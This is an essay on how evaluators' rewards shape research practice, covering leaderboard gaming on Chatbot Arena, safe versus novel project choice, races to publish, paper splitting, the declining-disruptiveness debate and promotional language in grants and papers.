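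Singh and colleagues trained the same model with different amounts of Arena data and measured how often it won on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions designed to resemble the site's. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture, while the benefits for other tasks were limited. Arena replied that a language model does the judging on ArenaHard, so the result is not evidence about human voters. Singh and colleagues noted that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena scores. But that correlation comes from models in general and may not hold for a model trained on this kind of question. The experiment shows that a developer can raise a model's score on a narrow target without improving it much elsewhere, but it does not show how much the model's human ranking would have changed.

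Arena denied favouring large companies. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that Cohere had tested more models before release in early 2025 than OpenAI or xAI. Outsiders can't easily tell who knew about the policy. Either way, the public sees one score and doesn't know how many others the company discarded.

### The case for shared tests

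Before shared benchmarks became common, readers had little basis for comparing claims. Lipton and Steinhardt cited a 1988 complaint by Cohen and Howe that AI researchers seldom published any evaluation of their systems and mostly just described them. A table of scores on a common test was a great improvement. An author can call any method "groundbreaking", but a method can't score 85% on a well-kept test without answering most of the questions correctly. The score on a good benchmark therefore measures some of the merit M in the formula, whereas an adjective mostly adds to the presentation P.

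When teams compete for years on one benchmark, they might fit their systems to its test images without making them better at recognising others. Recht and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new test images in the same way as the originals for ImageNet, the leading benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. The systems scored lower on the new images, but their ranking largely held, which suggests that the systems with higher scores on the original images mostly were better.

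This is the best evidence that the signal can persist under heavy competition. It applies most clearly to large differences, such as those between systems several years apart, and can't show that a half-point lead is meaningful. The SWE-bench Verified results are consistent with this. Xu and colleagues could not separate the top 13 entries from one another, but their method placed the other 160 in lower groups.

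Strong results can also be worth publishing before anyone understands what produced them. The 2012 paper that made neural networks the standard approach to ImageNet combined several techniques without testing each one separately, and some later proved unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt accepted that, because the result was so good and the experiments were so expensive, it might not have been worth delaying the paper for further tests.

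Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that research communities were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets. Sharing datasets makes results easier to compare, but any quirk in them then affects a large share of the research. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* describes a loop in which an emphasis on performance leads later researchers to do more work on performance. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) argues that even accuracy involves choosing what to count.

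### Changing what reviewers and leaderboards reward

Reviewer guidelines now put less weight on the top score. ACL (2023) welcomed reproductions of earlier results, literature reviews and analyses of models. NeurIPS tells reviewers of theory papers that a new algorithm need not outperform the best applied methods, and NeurIPS (2026) wants the competitions it hosts to produce scientific insight and lasting resources, "not just a leaderboard". Lipton and Steinhardt proposed that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job. Reviewers should favour a paper that tests one simple idea and reports two others that failed over a paper that combines all three without finding out which one worked.

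Other changes would make the missing results visible. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), which covers methods for data such as social networks, adds simple baselines to a paper's results if the authors left them out, and highlights how often those baselines are competitive. *MetaLead* (2026) is a dataset that records every result in a paper, including baselines and partial versions of the method, not only the best. Willison wanted every top score on Chatbot Arena to have a footnote giving the number of versions the company had tried and their results. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

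Oh asked authors to write "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they have shown. He doubted that many would do this unless others did too, because cautious authors compete with others who claim the state of the art, and conferences don't penalise overclaiming. He complained that reviewers still routinely ask for comparisons with the latest top system, five years after ACL told its reviewers not to judge papers by that comparison alone.

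## Choosing safe and incremental projects

Researchers who chase a benchmark have usually already chosen a problem. They can also try to please evaluators earlier, by choosing a problem whose solution evaluators are likely to accept. This is hard to detect because an avoided project leaves no abstract to compare with the data. Most of the evidence comes from finished projects and the rewards scientists got for them.

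### The payoff from a safe project

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, used the chemicals in biomedical papers to measure how adventurous the papers were. They took about 6.5 million abstracts that the US National Library of Medicine had labelled with at least two chemicals each, and linked two chemicals whenever an article mentioned both. An article can repeat an existing link, make a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a chemical new to the network, which they called a jump. They divided both repeated and new links into those within a cluster of related chemicals and those between clusters, which, with jumps, makes five strategies.

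Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in published papers were repeats, 12.4% were new and 1.8% were jumps. These shares hardly changed, although the number of untried pairs rose from 22 to 188 for every known link. Foster and colleagues concluded that scientists were increasingly sticking to what was already known. But the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of chemicals, and the number of scientists doesn't, so scientists would test a shrinking share of the untried pairs even if their willingness to take risks stayed the same. The steady 14% for new links and jumps could just as well mean that they were about as willing to take risks in 2008 as in 1983.

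Adventurous papers received more citations, but adventurous projects are more likely to fail and produce no paper. Foster and colleagues calculated how often one would have to succeed for a scientist who cared only about citations to choose it. A project with a new link would need to succeed at least 76% as often as a repeat, and a jump at least 65% as often. The table assumes that 80% of safe projects end in a paper.

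| Type of project | Average citations per paper | Chance of a paper needed to break even | Chance that three in a row fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 80% | 0.8% |
| New link | 11.00 | 61% | 6% |
| Jump | 12.90 | 52% | 11% |

At these odds, all three types average 6.7 citations per project started. But a young scientist who attempts three jumps has a one in nine chance of having nothing to show when a fixed-term job ends, so an equal average is not enough to make the risk attractive.

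Foster and colleagues thought that risky projects probably fail too often to be worth the risk on average. They couldn't check, because failed projects don't appear in a database of publications. They also found that the winners of 137 prizes made new links and jumps more often than typical scientists did, and suggested that scientists take such risks in the hope of exceptional success. Alternatively, scientists with secure jobs and large labs may be freer to take risks and also win more prizes.

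The rewards of novel work also tend to come late. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) counted a paper as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field and year than comparable papers without novelty, according to the researchers' summary for Social Science Space. That is a chance of roughly 1.4% instead of 1%, so nearly all highly novel papers still weren't in the top 1%.

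*Bias against novelty in science* (2016), another summary by the same researchers, published by LSE, reports that moderately novel papers took at least nine years to become more likely than ordinary ones to be highly cited. Universities and funders often count citations over two or three years, and NIH's standard research grant lasts three to five, so a scientist would have to apply for renewal before that advantage appeared.

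Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with 18% lower impact factors. Wang and colleagues suggest that such papers have trouble getting into the leading journals. This might explain part of the delay in citations, since fewer people read the other journals. However, papers that combine unusual sources may just suit specialist journals, which tend to have lower impact factors. Novel papers also seem to spend longer at the journal before publication, according to *Higher novelty longer handling process* (Information Matters, 2022), which is based on about 700,000 publications.

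### Novel proposals in front of a panel

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Scientists submitted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine diseases, such as diabetes. Each of 142 accomplished medical scientists scored 15 randomly assigned proposals for likely impact, from 1 to 10. The reviewers did not know the applicants' names or one another's scores.

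Boudreau and colleagues counted a proposal as more novel if more of the pairs among its subject keywords had never appeared together in PubMed. They estimated that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel one if their other features were the same (standard error 0.64). But scores rose with novelty at first, and the fall came from the most novel fifth of proposals.

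Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, so the random assignment can't settle whether novelty caused the lower scores. They controlled for the applicant's publications and the proposal's subject and length, which limited this analysis to 689 scores. At about 14 scores per proposal, that is roughly 50 proposals, so the most novel fifth may contain only about ten. They also couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really were less worth funding.

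Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. The random assignment supports the claim that closeness caused the lower scores here. Boudreau and colleagues think that close experts notice more of a proposal's flaws, while everyone can see its merits.

Funding panels can change what scientists study even if no applicant deliberately chooses a safe project. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier work that found applicants drop between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject.

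### Why journals can favour novelty when panels don't

Journals seem to favor novel work. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) used review files, including those of rejected manuscripts, for 20,538 submissions to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submissions to 47 physics journals. It measured a manuscript's novelty by how unusual its rarest pairs of cited journals were, and its conventionality by how common its typical pairs were.

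The journals accepted 32% of manuscripts on average. After adjusting for other factors, they accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Most of this advantage came from editors, who sent novel manuscripts to reviewers more often. In the combined data, reviewers' recommendations were only weakly related to novelty, although reviewers for the physics journals favoured it.

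Timing may partly explain the difference between journals and panels. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite Gross and Bergstrom's theory that review before the work is done discourages risky research, while review afterwards encourages it. By the time a paper reaches a journal, its authors have results they can use to persuade a sceptic.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose readers think a safe idea has an 80% chance of being right and a risky one a 10% chance. The scientist testing each idea then gets a result 20 times as likely if the idea is right as if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, readers should multiply the odds in favour of each idea by 20.

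| Idea | Readers' belief before the work | Belief after the result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 99% | 19 points |
| Risky | 10% | 69% | 59 points |

A grant panel judges a project before the experiment is run, so it will prefer the safe idea unless the risky one would be far more valuable. A journal editor who wants papers that change readers' minds will prefer the risky idea. But the editor only sees that paper if the experiment works, so the scientist still bears the risk. A journal's preference for novel papers therefore doesn't necessarily make a novel project a good choice for the scientist.

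The studies also measured different things. By Teplitskiy and colleagues' definitions, a manuscript can be both conventional and novel if it cites mostly familiar combinations of sources and a few unusual ones. Conventionality mattered more than novelty. Journals accepted the most conventional fifth of manuscripts 19.9 percentage points more often than the least conventional fifth, and the most successful manuscripts tended to be familiar work with an unusual element. This resembles Boudreau and colleagues' finding that a little novelty helped a proposal but a lot hurt it.

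*Cell* was an exception. Its editors were 10.2 percentage points less likely to send the most conventional manuscripts to reviewers than the least conventional, and 14.5 points more likely to send the most novel than the least novel. Authors aiming at *Cell* therefore have a reason to be adventurous that those aiming at *Cell Reports* mostly lack.

### Racing for important results

Evaluators also reward scientists for being first. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules and deposit them in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores each structure on technical measures, such as the finest detail that the data can show. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to measure the quality of the work without relying on reviewers' opinions or citations.

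The study estimated each project's potential from facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as how many papers already existed about the protein. Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to involve a race between teams than those at the 10th, which implies a rise from about 7% to 11%. Scientists finished the high-potential projects more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The scientists had crowded into important topics rather than retreating to dull ones, and had done the work less carefully.

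Important proteins might be harder to study. Hill and Stein tested this on structural genomics groups, which governments fund to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups have less reason to race, because only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality would fall as steeply with rising potential in their work as in everyone else's, but it fell less.

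Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. The researchers said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on a very competitive project. Survey answers are weaker evidence than laboratory behaviour, but these agree with the protein data.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment at about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate that repairing rushed work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

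Being beaten to publication harms scientists less than many of them fear. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of the same archive, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they received less attention than the winners. According to iSchools, losers were nearly 20% less likely to get into a top journal, and a survey of 877 structural biologists found that they overestimated both the chance of losing and the harm it would do. Some of the rushing therefore comes from overestimating these risks.

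### Funding that tolerates failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He put most of his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the techniques that resulted. His case shows that reviewers can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show how often, partly because scientists who ignored similar advice and failed are less likely to have written about it.

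Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for a broader test at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder that supports people instead of specific projects. HHMI usually appoints scientists for five years at first and lets them change direction. Its first review is lenient. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% at the second, and a scientist's recent achievements clearly affected the decision only at the second.

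Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mostly on funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They dropped scientists with no close match in the other group and weighted the rest to make the groups similar. In the working paper version, they estimated that an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the 1% most cited by 96%. The HHMI scientists' lead only appeared four or five years after the appointment, which is longer than many grants last. They also moved further from their earlier topics than the comparison group did.

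Azoulay and colleagues also found that HHMI scientists published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. They interpreted this as a sign of greater risk-taking. But the scientists published 39% more papers overall, so the share that did this badly may not have risen. The change of topics and the near doubling of top papers are stronger evidence of risk-taking.

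HHMI doesn't choose scientists at random, and its committees may be good at picking people who were about to try something new. It also gives them a lot of money. Per dollar, HHMI scientists published no more papers than those on NIH grants. When HHMI scientists applied to NIH, its panels scored their applications more harshly than the comparison group's. The panels may have disliked adventurous proposals, or HHMI scientists may have put less work into applications they didn't need.

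### Splitting one study into several papers

At renewal, HHMI asked its scientists for only their five most notable papers, although they had published 29 on average in the five years after their appointment. Under this rule, a scientist gains little by dividing a study into several small papers.

Evaluators who count every paper create the opposite incentive. Suppose a study has three findings, and journals would accept 45% of papers that report all three but only 25% of papers that report one. A scientist can expect 0.45 publications from writing one paper and 0.75 from writing three, with a 58% chance of publishing at least one of the three if the decisions are independent. Splitting the study in three raises the expected number of publications as long as each small paper is more than a third as likely to be accepted as the large one.

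This advantage exists even if the small papers are plainly weaker. Reviewers have to read three manuscripts instead of one, and readers have to put the findings back together. Splitting the work can be reasonable, since three unrelated findings may belong in separate papers.

People have long complained that the rules of credit encourage thin work. Charles Darwin objected to the custom of naming a species after the first person to describe it because it put "a premium on hasty and careless work" (quoted in Hill and Stein). Splitting a study into several papers also makes a field look more incremental than it is. If every scientist ran the same experiments as before but published each in three parts, the average paper would add less to what people know, even though nobody had become more cautious about what to study.

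### The dispute over declining disruptiveness

Some researchers think science as a whole has become more incremental. In 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported that both had become steadily less disruptive since the Second World War. *In search of innovative potential* describes how this finding started a public debate about whether science is stagnating.

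They used a measure called the CD index, which tests whether later papers treat a paper as a replacement for the work it built on. It counts the papers published in the following five years:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1, for work that strengthens what came before, to 1, for work that displaces it.

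Suppose ten later papers cite a paper, four of them also cite its references, and ten others cite only the references. The index is (6 − 4)/20, or 0.1. If the database has lost the paper's reference list, no later paper is counted as citing those references. The index becomes 10/10, so an ordinary paper gets the highest possible score of 1.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that this error produced the trend. Of the 22.5 million papers in the main data set, 972,161 had a score of exactly 1. A fault in the plotting software left these papers out of the published charts of scores, but the yearly averages included them. As databases improved, a smaller share of papers had missing references, and the average score fell.

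Holst and colleagues then read 100 of the papers with a score of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 did have references. When they removed all the papers with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. They also shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of references the same, and got nearly the same decline, although random citations cannot reflect a change in how scientists work.

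Park and colleagues responded to an earlier version of the criticism by pointing to the checks in their original study, but Holst and colleagues found that the faulty records had affected those checks too. A statistical model that accounted separately for papers without references explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 15%. The criticism is hard to answer for papers, though removing every score of 1 also removes some correct ones, and a small decline could still be real. For patents, part of the decline remained.

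It's also unclear how well the index identifies important work. *Breaking down the relationship between disruption scores and citation counts* reports that the most-cited papers in computer science and physics tend to have lower disruption scores, and that this pattern has strengthened in recent decades. A paper can be very useful because it extends earlier work that researchers still need to cite.

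### Other reasons for incremental science

Even a real decline in disruptive work would not show that evaluators had caused it. *In search of innovative potential* discusses two other possible explanations. The easiest discoveries may already have been made, and scientists now need longer training to reach the edge of what their field knows, which economists call the *burden of knowledge*. An ageing profession could also reduce disruptive work. *Scientists disrupt less but more persistently with career aging* (2026) found that scientists become less likely to publish highly disruptive papers as their careers go on, but that the disruptive papers they do publish are less likely to be displaced quickly.

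Teams have grown as well, and a large team may prefer dependable projects because it has many salaries to pay and many junior members who need papers. It may also be better able to take on a risky side project. Publication counts are closer to an evaluator effect, because committees choose to use them, but counting papers could encourage small ones even if every reviewer preferred ambitious ones.

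Comparisons within one field and period help separate these causes. A growing burden of knowledge affects everyone who works on proteins, so it doesn't easily explain why, in groups that had little need to publish first, quality fell less steeply as a project's potential rose. Scientists funded by HHMI and NIH worked in the same fields in the same years, so the terms of funding are a more plausible cause of their different choices, although HHMI had selected its scientists and gave them generous budgets.

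In the chemistry data, new links and jumps made up about the same share of published work in 2008 as in 1983, even though the burden of knowledge and growing competition for grants should both have made risky work rarer over time. This is easier to explain if the pressure to play safe is long-standing than if it is recent.

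## How promotional habits spread among researchers

Scientists may exaggerate on purpose because they think it works, or because funders and reviewers ask for stronger claims. They may also copy successful colleagues without thinking of it as exaggeration. Promotional habits may also spread because the researchers who have them win more grants, stay in science and train more students. All of these can happen at once, but they call for different remedies. An appeal to honesty might discourage deliberate exaggeration but would do little about a habit that researchers don't know they have.

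### Authors who exaggerate on purpose

In 2009 the UK's research councils began asking grant applicants to explain how people outside universities might benefit from their research. For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (2017), Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed 50 academics in the UK and Australia about these "impact statements". According to Times Higher Education, the interviewees were senior staff at two research-intensive universities, and some had reviewed such statements. Interviewees called the predictions "charades" and "made-up stories". One British professor, asked about such a claim, replied, "Would I believe it? No, would it help me get the money – yes." An Australian professor thought anyone who never embellished would be in trouble with their head of department. A lecturer denied that this was lying and called it being imaginative.

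Fifty interviews at two universities can show that some academics knowingly exaggerate, and why, but not how many do. Someone who admits to exaggerating also has a reason to claim that everybody does it. In *Impact sensationalism*, Chubb and Watermeyer (2016) complained that headlines about their study had overstated its findings. They also quoted Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, who said that only a small number of proposals went too far and that expert reviewers could tell plausible claims from fictitious ones.

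The interviewees disagreed about whether impact statements affected funding decisions. The research councils said scientific excellence came first, and they let applicants explain why they expected no impact. Some applicants may therefore have exaggerated for little or no benefit. In the formula S = M + wP + e, authors respond to what they believe w is, which may be higher than its real value.

Authors also give way to reviewers after submitting a paper. *Peer Review and the Social Construction of Knowledge in the Management Discipline* (Bedeian, 2004) reports a survey of 173 lead authors whose articles had appeared in two leading management journals between 1999 and 2001. Nearly a quarter admitted making changes they thought were incorrect to satisfy an editor or reviewer, and 38.7% thought some of the requested changes were matters of personal preference. The survey covers only published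 authors, so it leaves out those who refused to make changes and withdrew their papers. Some of the changes that authors thought were incorrect may also have been right.

Changes made during peer review don't necessarily make papers more promotional. Bedeian describes a study by Myers, who followed two biology manuscripts through several rounds of review. The authors tried to make their claims of originality as strong as possible, and the reviewers tried to fit the claims into what the field already knew. Reviewers like these force authors to claim some novelty but limit how much, because a paper that claims too little looks unoriginal and one that claims too much looks irrelevant to existing research.

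### Funders and reviewers who ask for it

After Millar and colleagues reported that hype had grown in NIH grant applications, some commentators asked whether NIH was partly responsible. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, then looked for the 139 adjectives from that study in 16,495 NIH notices inviting grant applications. NIH had used all but one of them. Between 1992 and 2020, their combined frequency rose by 41%, from 7,737 to 10,914 uses per million words.

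Much of this increase may not be hype. "Key" gained 1,003 uses per million and "senior" gained 555, and NIH's standard term for the main people on a project is "senior/key personnel". Without those two words, the increase is about 22%. Millar and colleagues acknowledge that words such as "key", "successful" and "scalable" may not be promotional in a funding notice.

For 55 of the adjectives, the yearly trend in the notices was correlated with the trend in grant applications. As with applications and journal abstracts, this is weak evidence, because both series were rising anyway. Words that suddenly became popular in both, such as "transformative", "scalable" and "impactful", are more persuasive evidence. But Millar and colleagues compared the two series only within the same year, so they can't tell whether applicants copied NIH, NIH copied applicants, or both followed a wider fashion. They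 suggest that hype in applications may have grown partly in response to NIH's instructions. To test this, someone would need to match each notice with the applications it attracted and check whether those applicants used the notice's words more than other applicants did that year.

Evaluators can also encourage promotion without using promotional words themselves. NIH reviewers judge significance and innovation, and NeurIPS reviewers judge significance and originality, so an applicant who never claims to be innovative leaves one of the criteria unaddressed. Marginal Revolution's *Scientists are gushing too much* (2016) presents the argument that academics whose work is graded as "world leading" will try to sound world leading. The UK's 2014 national assessment of university research included four-page narratives about the benefits of past research, with more than £4 billion at stake. Social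 Science Space (2023) called that format "almost an invitation to embellish".

Researchers get the clearest instructions to promote their work from individual reviewers. In the BioMed Central journals, reviewers asked for added spin in 15% of the papers. Bedeian describes reviewers who ask authors to change their hypotheses after the results are in, or to drop hypotheses the results didn't support. Readers seldom learn of these changes, and the published paper looks as if its authors had predicted the result.

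### Copying successful colleagues

Most scientists learn to write papers and proposals from their supervisors and from successful examples. The evidence that they learn hype this way is indirect. The youngest applicants to the Novo Nordisk Foundation used the most promotional words, as one would expect if they had learned from more recent examples. But young applicants also have shorter records and may feel they have to sell their ideas harder. The advice in formal training is mixed. One chemistry publisher tells authors to explain to the editor why their work is significant, but to keep overused words such as "novel" out of their titles.

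The academic job market could help a few departments' habits spread widely. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites evidence that graduates of a small number of elite universities fill most new tenure-track posts. Researchers elsewhere may also imitate prominent scientists they have never met. A direct test would compare students' wording with their supervisors' and check whether the similarity lasted after the students set up their own labs. This would at least separate habits learned in training from field-wide fashions.

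### Habits that spread without anyone choosing them

Smaldino and McElreath argue that bad research habits can spread even if every scientist is honest and nobody responds to incentives. Natural selection needs only a trait that varies, affects survival or reproduction, and is at least partly inherited. Research meets these conditions because labs differ in their methods, some methods produce more publications, and students take their supervisors' methods to new labs. Over time, the methods that produce more publications become more common.

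Smaldino and McElreath built a computer simulation to check this reasoning. It contains 100 labs, and each has a level of effort between 1 and 100, meaning how much care it takes to avoid false results. In the simplest version that bears on effort, the simulation repeats these steps a million times:

1. Each lab may start a study. Careful work takes longer, so a lab with effort 75 starts one 62.5% of the time and a lab with effort 1 always does.
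2. The lab tests a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, the lab gets a positive result 80% of the time. If it is false, the lab still gets a positive result with probability 0.8/(1 + 0.2e), where e is its effort.
3. The lab publishes every positive result and earns one point for each. It can't publish negative results.
4. The simulation picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten at random, and the one with the most points founds a new lab with the same level of effort, apart from an occasional small random change.

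All the labs start with an effort of 75, which gives the usual 5% false positive rate. The table uses the simulation's formulas to show what happens to labs with lower effort.

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5% | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

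In the simulation, a lab that cuts its effort from 75 to 15 publishes about two and a half times as many papers. A small part of the gain comes from working faster, and the rest comes from false positives. Average effort falls and false findings come to dominate the literature, although no lab decides to be careless.

Smaldino and McElreath then let labs repeat one another's studies. Journals published every replication, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly when replications made up half of all studies. They explain that careful labs can do better on average, but some careless labs escape detection by luck. Those few get the highest scores, and the highest-scoring labs start the new ones.

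Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found that the original code mistakenly ignored changes in how often each lab chose to replicate. With the mistake fixed, labs first moved almost entirely to replications, because journals always published them, then moved back once careless work on new hypotheses brought greater rewards. Effort fell to the same low level as in the original, so the main conclusion held.

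The simulation shows that the argument is consistent, but not that science works this way. It rewards labs almost entirely for the number of publications, while real committees also consider a scientist's topic, reputation and quality of work. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge this and say there is still plenty of good science. They also assume that a careless lab detects true effects as often as a careful one, which probably overstates the advantage of carelessness.

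Their real-world evidence is a collection of 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. On average, the studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period despite repeated warnings. The simulation predicts that methods get worse, but the methods in these studies stayed about equally poor. Small studies may have persisted simply because large ones are expensive.

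The same process could spread promotional wording, which is much easier for a lab to change than its methods. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, promotional words made up 1.02% of funded applications and 0.98% of rejected ones. Since about one application in six won funding, the winners' rate was roughly 0.03 percentage points above the average applicant's. If each year's applicants matched the previous year's winners, and this gap stayed the same, the rate of promotional wording would double in about 30 years. If they closed only half the gap each year, it would take about 60.

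Promotional wording in NIH abstracts roughly doubled in 35 years. If applicants copy winning proposals, a difference in wording between winners and losers too small to notice in a single round could produce a change of that size. This doesn't show that copying caused the increase, because the evidence comes from two different funders and nobody has measured how closely applicants copy winners. The words could also spread without reviewers rewarding them. If better proposals merely happened to contain more promotional words, applicants who copied the winners' style would spread the words without the quality.

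### The cost of keeping up

A simple economic model shows why authors might keep exaggerating even if they would all prefer to stop. Suppose each author exaggerates by an amount h, where zero means describing the work exactly as it is. Readers know the typical amount in the field, H, and subtract it from everyone's claims. An author therefore gains only by exaggerating more than readers expect, and gains b for each extra unit. Exaggeration also has a cost, such as discomfort or the risk that someone checks, which grows faster as the claims get wilder. Write the cost as ch²/2, where c sets how steep it is. The author's payoff is

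U = b(h − H) − ch²/2

One author in a large field can't change the overall level of exaggeration, H. For an author who exaggerates by h, exaggerating slightly more adds a benefit of b per unit and a penalty of ch per unit. The author's best choice is where the two are equal, at h = b/c, which doesn't depend on H and so is the same whatever everyone else does. If b is 1 and c is 2, every author chooses 0.5.

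| One author's choice | Payoff if the others don't exaggerate | Payoff if the others exaggerate by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No exaggeration | 0 | −0.5 |
| Exaggerate by 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

If everyone exaggerates by 0.5, readers subtract 0.5 and nobody gains, but exaggerating still lowers each author's payoff by 0.25. They would all be better off if everyone wrote plainly. An author who writes plainly while the others exaggerate does worst, with a payoff of −0.5, because readers subtract exaggeration that isn't there. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

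The loss to each author in such a field is b²/2c, so doubling the reward for exaggeration quadruples the loss. The recent fall in NIH's success rate may have increased that reward, because polish raises an applicant's chances by a larger proportion when funding is scarce.

In the model, authors reach an exaggeration level of 0.5 and stay there as long as b and c don't change, so the growth in promotional words over several decades needs a further explanation. Competition may have raised b. Writing software, among other things, may have lowered c. Times Higher Education's *AI's hyperbole ‘making journal abstracts harder to read’* (2025) reported that scholars had traced a recent rise in grandiose words to the launch of ChatGPT. Or the words may have weakened through semantic bleaching, in which case word counts would rise even though h had not changed.

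The least realistic assumption is probably that readers discount exaggerated claims by exactly the right amount. Experienced reviewers may come close, but journalists and the public have less practice. If readers discount too little, exaggeration benefits authors and misleads readers, and some weak work gets more attention than it deserves.

### When exaggeration still carries information

In the model, readers can still choose the best work, because everyone exaggerates their claims by 0.5 and the order of the papers stays the same. But readers learn nothing from the exaggeration, since it is equal in every paper. Vinkers made a similar point in The Scientist's *Trending Positively*: "If everything is ‘robust’ and ‘novel,’ then there is no distinction."

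Bold wording becomes evidence of quality if exaggerating is riskier for weak work than for strong work. Researchers with a weak paper might fear that a reviewer will check their boldest claim. If the penalty parameter c is 4 for them and 2 for researchers with a strong paper, the first group chooses an exaggeration level of 0.25 and the second chooses 0.5. Yang and Zhang found that promotional introductions went with favourable comments only for the most novel papers, which would fit this explanation, though their evidence was weak.

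Exaggerating can also be harder for some authors than others for reasons unrelated to merit, and it then misleads readers. Suppose a scrupulous author with a c of 4 writes a paper worth 7.0, and a less scrupulous one with a c of 2 writes a paper worth 6.9. They exaggerate by 0.25 and 0.5, so the papers look like 7.25 and 7.4. Readers who subtract the same amount from both will choose the weaker paper. This could disadvantage any group that is less willing to promote itself. Lerchenmueller and colleagues found that women used fewer positive words than men to describe their research.

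### Journal rules and other remedies

Some journals restrict promotional words. The *Journal of the American Chemical Society* does not allow "First" or "Novel" in titles, according to a copy of its guidelines in X-MOL's *Important Manuscript Submission Requirements and Notices*. Enago's *Why You Should Avoid Purple Prose in Academic Writing* reports that the *Journal of Organic Chemistry* lists thirteen words that authors should keep out of titles, including "elegant", "unique" and "unprecedented", and that its editors may ask authors to tone down evaluative language elsewhere.

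No study seems to have tested whether such rules reduce exaggeration. In the model, a rule that binds everyone has an advantage over individual restraint, because no author has to be the only one writing plainly. The rule would help in the model even if some exaggeration remained. If stricter editing raised c from 2 to 4, authors would exaggerate half as much and lose half as much.

Authors can easily get around rules against particular words. An author who can't write "unprecedented" can write "remarkable", or move the word to the abstract. Such rules also remove some honest claims, since Batalo and colleagues found that "novel" often serves a purpose. Software could help editors judge each use in context, but people would first have to agree on what counts as hype. A pilot study presented at the Peer Review Congress found that this was subjective, especially for words such as "emerging"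 and "latest".

*The as-is journal review process* (Tsang and Frey, 2006) proposes that journals accept or reject each manuscript as it stands, after one round of review, so that reviewers can't push authors into changes they don't believe in. Authors would then be responsible for every idea in their papers. The policy would stop reviewers from demanding spin, but also from getting it removed. In the BioMed Central journals, authors deleted two thirds of the examples of spin that reviewers found, so the policy could leave more spin in papers overall.

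Changing the rewards would address more of the problem. Smaldino and McElreath doubt that stricter journals would be enough while careers depend on publication, and they want institutions to stop counting papers. They warn that whoever changes first may be at a disadvantage. If a university hires people with short publication lists, for example, its staff may lose out when they apply for grants elsewhere.

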